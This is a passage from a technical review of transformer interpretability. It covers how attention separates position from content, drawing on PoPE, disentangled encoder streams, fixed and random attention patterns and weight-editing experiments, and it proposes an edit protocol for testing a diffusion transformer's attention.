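| Run all 16.8 million sequences | 99.92% | about 140 trillion |
| Check the simpler sequences in their worst order | 95.31% | about 34 million |
| Also use the fact that attention rises with the number read | 70.2% | about 2 million |
| The same, without separating averages from deviations | 34.9% | about 2 million |

The last two rows show that splitting a quantity into an average and a deviation, as the position split does, can double what one can prove with a similar amount of work.

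The table of number scores is very nearly a single pattern. Gross and colleagues tried to establish this by approximating the embedding, query and key matrices one at a time. Each approximation was close, but they didn't know how the small errors combined, so they had to assume the worst case. That made the assumed error orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the resulting guarantee was worthless. Approximating the product as a whole worked better than approximating each matrix separately, and it let them guarantee an average accuracy of 67.5% without multiplying the matrices out in full.

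They suspect that larger networks will have the same difficulty, since there may be no short explanation of why errors in one layer don't build up in the next. A diffusion transformer with 12 layers, feed-forward parts and normalization is far more complex than the models they handled. Its first layer is easier to analyze. Passing the time embeddings alone through that layer's query-key product, as suggested earlier, would give the position part of every score, and one could then bound the content part. This would show where the first layer attends, but not how later layers use its output.

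## Experiments that rebuild or alter the model

Experiments can measure how much a component matters, which trained weights alone don't show. Researchers have retrained transformers with position and content kept apart, frozen or replaced their attention, and edited individual heads. Keeping position and content apart usually hurt performance only slightly and sometimes improved it, while fixed attention patterns worked well for some tasks and badly for others. Nearly all these experiments used language models. Similar edits could test Fu and colleagues' proposal on the diffusion transformer itself, where a formula gives the correct output.

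### Stopping content from shifting the preferred distance

With rotary embeddings, content sets the starting angles of the query and key arrows, which changes the distance at which two tokens score highest. Gopalakrishnan, Csordás and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" with Polar Coordinate Positional Embedding*, removed this effect with a design they call PoPE. Each number in a query or key gets its own arrow. Content sets only the arrow's length, which is always positive, and position sets its angle. The score for a token m places away is

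sum over k of aₖ bₖ cos(θₖ m + δₖ)

where aₖ and bₖ are the lengths of the query and key arrows, θₖ is the angle per place, and δₖ is a learned offset that is the same for every token.

For example, a component that turns by 1 radian per position might attend to either of two words. In the rotary version, the second word's key starts at an angle 2 radians from the first's. In PoPE, the two keys can differ only in length, and here the second is half as long as the first.

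| Places away | Rotary, first word | Rotary, second word | PoPE, first word | PoPE, second word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −0.42 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| 2 | −0.42 | 1.00 | −0.42 | −0.21 |
| 3 | −0.99 | 0.54 | −0.99 | −0.49 |

The rotary component gives the second word its highest score two places away, while the PoPE component ranks the distances in the same order for both words. But a whole head adds up many components, so content can still change which distance scores highest by lengthening some arrows more than others. PoPE makes position and content easier to use independently, but it doesn't split the score into a time term and a content term or change the values.

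To compare the designs, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues invented a task called Indirect Indexing. The model sees a string of letters, one letter from that string and a shift, and has to name the letter at that shift. For the string "kRbTzm", the letter "z" and the shift −3, the answer is "R". The real strings had 20 to 40 different letters and the shifts ran from −15 to +15. An eight-layer model has to find the given letter by its content, then move from it by position. The accuracies, averaged over three training runs, were:

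| Position encoding | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| PoPE | 94.8% |
| Rotary, on half the channels | 28.5% |
| ALiBi (a penalty that grows with distance), on half the heads | 27.4% |
| Rotary | 11.2% |
| Learned position vectors | 10.1% |
| Sine-and-cosine position vectors | 1.9% |

The lowest score is the score expected from random guessing among the 52 upper- and lower-case letters. Leaving half the channels unrotated lets a rotary model match on content alone, but this closed only a small part of the gap.

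The result concerns what a rotary network learns in training, not what it could represent. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues deliberately kept the training set fairly small, at a million examples, to see which design learns efficiently. Ordinary rotary networks evidently have trouble learning separate rules for content and position from that much data, but they might succeed with more.

The gains on real data were much smaller. PoPE lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) from 21.55 to 21.33 in a model with 124 million parameters, and from 15.85 to 15.45 in one with 774 million. It also improved predictions of piano music, Bach chorales and the human genome. On texts up to ten times longer than those in training, PoPE models still performed well, while rotary models got much worse. PoPE requires more computation, about 6% more for the largest model at 1,024 tokens and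 17% more at 4,096.

It isn't clear that separation explains the gains in language. When Gopalakrishnan and colleagues let the arrow lengths go negative, so that content could again reverse a component's preferences, perplexity in the smallest model rose to 21.57 and the advantage over rotary embeddings disappeared. That fits their explanation, but the advantage also disappeared (21.55) when they computed the lengths with ReLU, which never gives a negative length and so keeps content out of the angle just as well as the original function does. Unlike ReLU, the original function never reaches zero, so every component always contributes something, and this may matter as much as the separation. They don't report the same comparison for Indirect Indexing, where the effect was far larger.

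### Separate streams for position and content

PoPE still keeps position and content in one residual stream. Lequeu, Barboule and Piwowarski (2026), in *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders*, gave each its own stream. Every token in their model has 720 numbers for content and 48 for position, with separate query, key and value weights for each. A head's score is the sum of a content match, a position match and a learned bias for the distance between the tokens. The design omits the two mixed terms, content with position and position with content.

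The head then applies one attention pattern to both sets of values and returns each result to its own stream. The streams mix only in the feed-forward part. The model learns by filling in masked words using only the content stream.

Separation didn't noticeably hurt performance, so a language model at this scale can do without the mixed terms. The six-layer model averaged 0.78 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, against 0.79 for a rotary model, and both scored 0.86 on a question-answering test. The separated model also did better than the ordinary models on 42 of 65 tests of what linguistic information the token vectors hold. It had about 6% more parameters than most of the models it was compared with, but it also did better than a rotary model of the same total width in four of the five groups of tests, by up to 0.03. It did worse in the fifth, by 0.03.

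Lequeu and colleagues removed one part of each head's score at a time and measured how much its attention pattern changed, to find out what the head relied on. Across 500 documents, 9 of the 36 heads specialized in matching content, while position strongly affected the other 27. No head relied mainly on the distance bias, which supported the content heads, for example by stopping a token from attending to itself. So even when the architecture keeps position and content apart, some query-key products are still used for content after training.

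The streams did not keep position and content fully separate. Over successive layers, tokens from the same sentence moved closer together in the position stream, so it came to encode the document's structure as well as token order. That requires content, since the model has to detect where sentences end. When Lequeu and colleagues retrained the model with a separate feed-forward part for each stream, the sentence structure no longer appeared. These results make it more likely that the time coordinates in the networks of Fu and colleagues also pick up content after the first block.

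Position leaked into the content stream too. In layers two through five, a linear probe on the content stream predicted how far along its sentence a token was with an R² between 0.73 and 0.76, where 1 would be perfect. A probe on the position stream reached only 0.06. A value matrix that reads only from the "content" coordinates could therefore pass on positional information.

*Legible-by-Construction* tests passing each head's values through a sigmoid, which squeezes every channel into the range from 0 to 1, while leaving the queries, keys and output matrix unchanged. Extra training penalties push most channel values toward 0 and the rest toward 1. Because the sigmoid acts on each channel separately, one can no longer mix the value channels and undo the mixing in the output matrix, which removes an ambiguity described in the previous section.

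In a 125-million-parameter model with every head changed this way and both penalties on, 59% of the channels varied with the text and were clearly on or off most of the time. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 25.4% to 23.1%, and perplexity on the same test rose from 109 to 146. Changing only half the heads reduced performance very little. These figures come from one training run for each design. In versions trained with only one penalty, some channels responded to recognizable groups of words, such as "mind", "love" and "idea".

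The named channels show that values can carry content in readable form, but the 59% doesn't measure how many channels do. The criterion counts any channel that varies and is usually on or off. Because this model adds position vectors to its tokens, a channel that was on for the first hundred tokens and off afterwards would also count. Moving the same word to different positions and checking whether its channels change would distinguish channels that track content from those that track position. The experiment also doesn't show what values do in ordinary training, because the sigmoid and the penalties shaped them here.

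### Fixing the pattern

If a head's scores depend only on position, its attention pattern is the same for every input of a given length, so replacing the pattern with its average over those inputs changes nothing. Any drop in performance after the replacement is therefore evidence that attention depended on content somewhere in the model. A harmless replacement is weaker evidence that attention ignored content, because the head's output may not have mattered.

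In *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced attention heads' patterns with their averages over unlabelled text in six language models from the BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa families. They then trained a small classifier on the output of each otherwise frozen model. Replacing the patterns in every head reduced performance on six tasks by 8% on average. Replacing them only in the half of the heads that seemed to need their own patterns least made little difference.

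The 8% is hard to interpret without knowing how well the models do when tokens can't read each other at all. Hassid and colleagues measured that as well, by making each token attend only to itself. For the smaller RoBERTa model, the last column below gives the share of attention's benefit that the average patterns kept:

| Task | Real patterns | Average patterns | Each token reads itself | Benefit kept |
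|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 | all |
| Names of people and places | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.55 | about 90% |
| Sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 | about 65% |
| Grammatical acceptability | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.04 | about 65% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.63 | about 40% |
| Whether two sentences are paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 | about 40% |

A fixed attention pattern can supply a word's neighbours, which are most of what is needed to label it. Comparing two sentences requires finding the words that correspond, and their positions change between examples. The results in the theorems about training also depended on whether the useful token moves. The paraphrase figure is rough because all three scores are close.

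The method favours fixed patterns because Hassid and colleagues moved the marker for the end of a text to a fixed position, so that a constant pattern could put weight on it. This matters because about 40% of the heads put most of their weight on special tokens that mark the start or end of a text. Normally the end marker's position varies with the length of the text, and a head that attends to it wherever it appears is responding to content.

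The models lost more on predicting masked words, the task they were originally trained for. Their log perplexity rose by 1 to 1.5, from about 2. Hassid and colleagues think this is because the models were too specialized for the task to adapt to the change, not because the task needs more content-dependent attention. As evidence, they cite ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task and whose log perplexity rose by only 0.44. But ELECTRA was much worse at predicting masked words to begin with, so it had less accuracy to lose. On the six other tasks, better models also lost more from the replacement, which suggests that content-dependent attention is part of what makes them better.

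### Training around random queries and keys

Average patterns come from a model trained with normal attention. In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) instead restricted attention from the start of training. In one model, the query and key weights keep their random starting values while everything else trains, but the attention patterns still depend on the input. In a second model, MixiT, each head has a fixed random mixing pattern that is the same for every input.

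| Task | Everything trained | Random query and key weights | Random fixed patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the value paired with a key | 100% | 97.0% | 11.2% |
| Following a chain of repeated symbols | 99.99% | 96.7% | 48.6% |
| Adding ten-digit numbers | 98.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentiment of reviews | 90.6% | 90.9% | 92.6% |
| Log perplexity on Wikipedia (lower is better) | 2.78 | 3.07 | 3.73 |
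| Log perplexity on educational web pages | 3.05 | 3.16 | 4.08 |

The network formed an induction head even with its query and key weights frozen at random values. It could do so because an attention score depends on the token vectors as well as on the query-key product. Suppose the frozen product is diag(1, −1). A token at (0, 1) has a score of −1 with a copy of itself, and a token at (1, 0) has a score of +1. Training can't change the product, but it can move a token's vector from (0, 1) to (1, 0), so that a head that gave copies of the token low scores gives them high scores instead.

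A heat map of that network's query-key product would look equally random before and after training, even though its attention had become orderly. The network's other weights hold whatever it learned about where to attend. This is strong evidence against a general rule that query and key weights store temporal information. The heat maps of Fu and colleagues are consistent with this result, since they come from a model whose query and key weights were trained and developed a preference for time. But that preference may not be necessary for the task.

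Freezing still raised perplexity on Wikipedia by about a third compared with the standard model. Dong and colleagues describe the results on language as surprisingly close to the standard model's, but their scores are logarithms of perplexity, so this increase appears as a difference of 0.29.

MixiT did badly on the tasks that need retrieval and well on several others. Its attention patterns are random, which may explain part of its worse results on language. A model with well-chosen fixed patterns, such as always reading the preceding token, might do better. But retrieval would still be hard, because an attention layer with fixed patterns computes a linear function of its input, and finding the value that belongs to a given key is not linear.

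For Gaussian data, the correct score at each noise level is a linear function of the noisy data, so fixed attention patterns can be enough. The diffusion transformers of Fu and colleagues could therefore lose very little performance if their attention were replaced with fixed patterns, a change that would ruin a language model.

### Replacing a query-key product

Researchers can also test a reading of a head by writing the supposed rule into its weights. Bhargav and Gu (2024), in *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers*, did this in a small model of numerical sequences, which are closer than text to the data of Fu and colleagues. Each sequence follows the rule

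aₙ = c aₙ₋₁ + d

where aₙ and d are vectors with 40 entries and c is a single number. Both c and d differ between sequences, so the three-layer transformer has to infer them from the steps it has seen. Its mean squared error was 0.0001.

In the first layer, seven of the eight heads read from the preceding step. In the third layer, the query-key products looked like the identity matrix and the value-output products like the negative identity. Bhargav and Gu concluded that these heads find earlier steps whose vectors resemble the current one and subtract them. When c is negative and the sequence alternates, every second step is similar, and the attention pattern looks like a checkerboard. The pattern looks quite different for sequences that don't alternate. So the third-layer heads respond to content, even though the data are a time series.

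To test this reading, Bhargav and Gu changed five of the eight heads in the third layer. They filled each head's query matrix with random numbers and set the key matrix to its pseudoinverse, the closest thing to an inverse that a non-square matrix has. The product of the two matrices projects each token onto a random 64-dimensional subspace, where the head compares tokens by their inner product. It can't be the identity, because each head compresses a token's 128 numbers to 64. The new product retains nothing specific to the trained weights, yet the error stayed at 0.0001.

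This supports the idea that the heads only need to compare vectors for similarity, but the experiment lacks a control. Bhargav and Gu don't report the error with the five heads removed, or with random, unrelated query and key matrices. The model may simply tolerate changes well, since the error rose only to 0.0002 when they replaced the output of every head in the second layer with its average. The three unedited heads in the third layer could also account for most of the model's accuracy. Because this model adds position vectors to the data, a query-key product close to the identity compares positions as well as content.

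### A test protocol for the diffusion transformer

Fu and colleagues support their reading with plots of weights and scores, and don't report edits of this kind. It is unclear whether anyone has since made them on this model. They would take little compute, because the network has only 12 layers and most of the tests need no retraining. Because the data are Gaussian, researchers could also precisely measure the error in the network's estimate of the score after each edit, and how far the covariance of generated sequences departs from Γ and from Σ.

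The edits can distinguish three accounts of the trained network. In the first, proposed by Fu and colleagues, the query-key products hold Γ and the value matrices hold Σ. In the second, queries and keys still select steps by position, but the values only copy content and the feed-forward layers hold Σ. In the third, heads find nearby steps by comparing data.

| Edit | Γ in queries and keys, Σ in values | Position in queries and keys, Σ in feed-forward layers | Heads compare data |
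|---|---|---|---|
| Zero the time-with-time block | Temporal pattern lost, Σ kept | Temporal pattern lost, Σ kept | Little change |
| Zero the content-with-content block | Little change | Little change | Temporal pattern lost |
| Zero the value weights on content | Both lost | Temporal pattern lost, Σ kept | Temporal pattern lost |
| Zero the value weights on time | Little change | Little change | Little change |
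| Swap two time embeddings | Attention follows the embeddings | Attention follows the embeddings | Attention follows the data |
| Freeze each pattern at its average | No change | No change | Some loss, perhaps small |

**Query-key blocks.** Zeroing the time-with-time block in the softmax network that Fu and colleagues constructed would make all scores equal, so each of the 128 steps would get a weight of 1/128. If the correlation at a gap of h steps is exp(−h²/64), the setting that Fu and colleagues state for the U-Net comparison, the correction for row totals would then multiply each weight by about 14, to about 0.11. The generated sequences would be constant over time except near the ends, with about 11% of the correct variance and the relations among the 8 entries intact. A trained network needn't behave exactly like this, but if it separates the roles, its temporal pattern should degrade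 far more than its spatial one.

Under all three accounts, zeroing the mixed blocks should change little. However, DiT adds a shift to each coordinate before attention. A constant shift in the content coordinates, multiplied by the content-with-time block, gives a term that depends only on the position read. If removing this block matters, researchers should check that term before concluding that content is involved. Each edit also needs a control that zeroes random weights of the same total size, since any large change may disrupt the later layers.

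Zeroing the value weights on content stops the steps from exchanging data, so temporal dependence disappears regardless of where Γ is stored. The effect on Σ, however, depends on where Σ is stored. If the value weights hold it, as in the constructed network, the score estimate becomes −(x − αₜμ)/σₜ². This is correct for data that always equal their mean, so generated sequences would have almost no variance. If feed-forward layers hold Σ instead, each step would still have the right relations among its entries but would be independent of the other steps.

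Retraining one part of a trained network at a time would test the claim more directly. One test would change Σ in the data and retrain only the value and output matrices. Another would change Γ and retrain only the query and key matrices. The account of Fu and colleagues predicts that the network will adapt well in both tests, and that it will fail if the pairings are swapped. Their ReLU construction, however, stores the numbers of Γ in its value matrices, so retraining those alone would be enough for a new Γ. The feed-forward layers must stay frozen, or they could make up for the frozen attention weights, as other layers did in the experiments of Dong and colleagues.

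**Time embeddings.** Swapping the embeddings of two steps while leaving the data in place shows whether a head matches on time or on data. In the temperature example from the first section, Wednesday's head gives Monday a weight of 0.14 and Tuesday 0.34. If the two days exchange embeddings, these weights swap and the output rises from 0.45 to 1.06. A head that compares temperatures keeps its weights of 0.71 and 0.04. The test is easiest to interpret in the first layer, where no earlier layer has mixed data into the time coordinates. High noise levels are also a better place to start, because a swapped sequence then looks much like an ordinary one.

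**Frozen patterns.** The frozen attention patterns must be averaged separately for each diffusion step, since DiT's scaling can change a head's pattern with the noise level even if the head ignores the data. If freezing clearly made the model worse, that would show that the network uses content to decide where to read. Little or no loss would be harder to interpret, because heads that compare data have average patterns that favour nearby time steps. On Gaussian sequences, these averages may work nearly as well as the original patterns, or even better if averaging removes random variation. The embedding swap can distinguish such heads from heads that ignore the data.

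**Non-separable data.** Researchers should repeat these experiments on data whose entries change at different speeds, as in the autoregressive example with two measurements. Suppose four of the eight entries fade slowly and the other four fade quickly. Researchers could alter the query-key product of one head and see which entries change. If queries and keys hold a temporal pattern common to all entries, all eight should lose their temporal correlation to a similar degree. If each head pairs a temporal pattern with certain entries, the loss should be concentrated in those entries. A mixed result wouldn't rule out such pairing, because purely positional heads can divide the same computation in many ways. Researchers should then examine the sum over heads.

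The experiment needs several training runs because the bracket models of the previous section learned different attention patterns from different starting weights. Five or more runs on the same data would show whether the effect of each edit is stable, and further runs with a newly drawn Σ would show whether it depends on the particular covariance. If the time-with-time block matters in every run but the effect of the value edits varies, the results would be evidence for positional attention but wouldn't establish where the network stores Σ.
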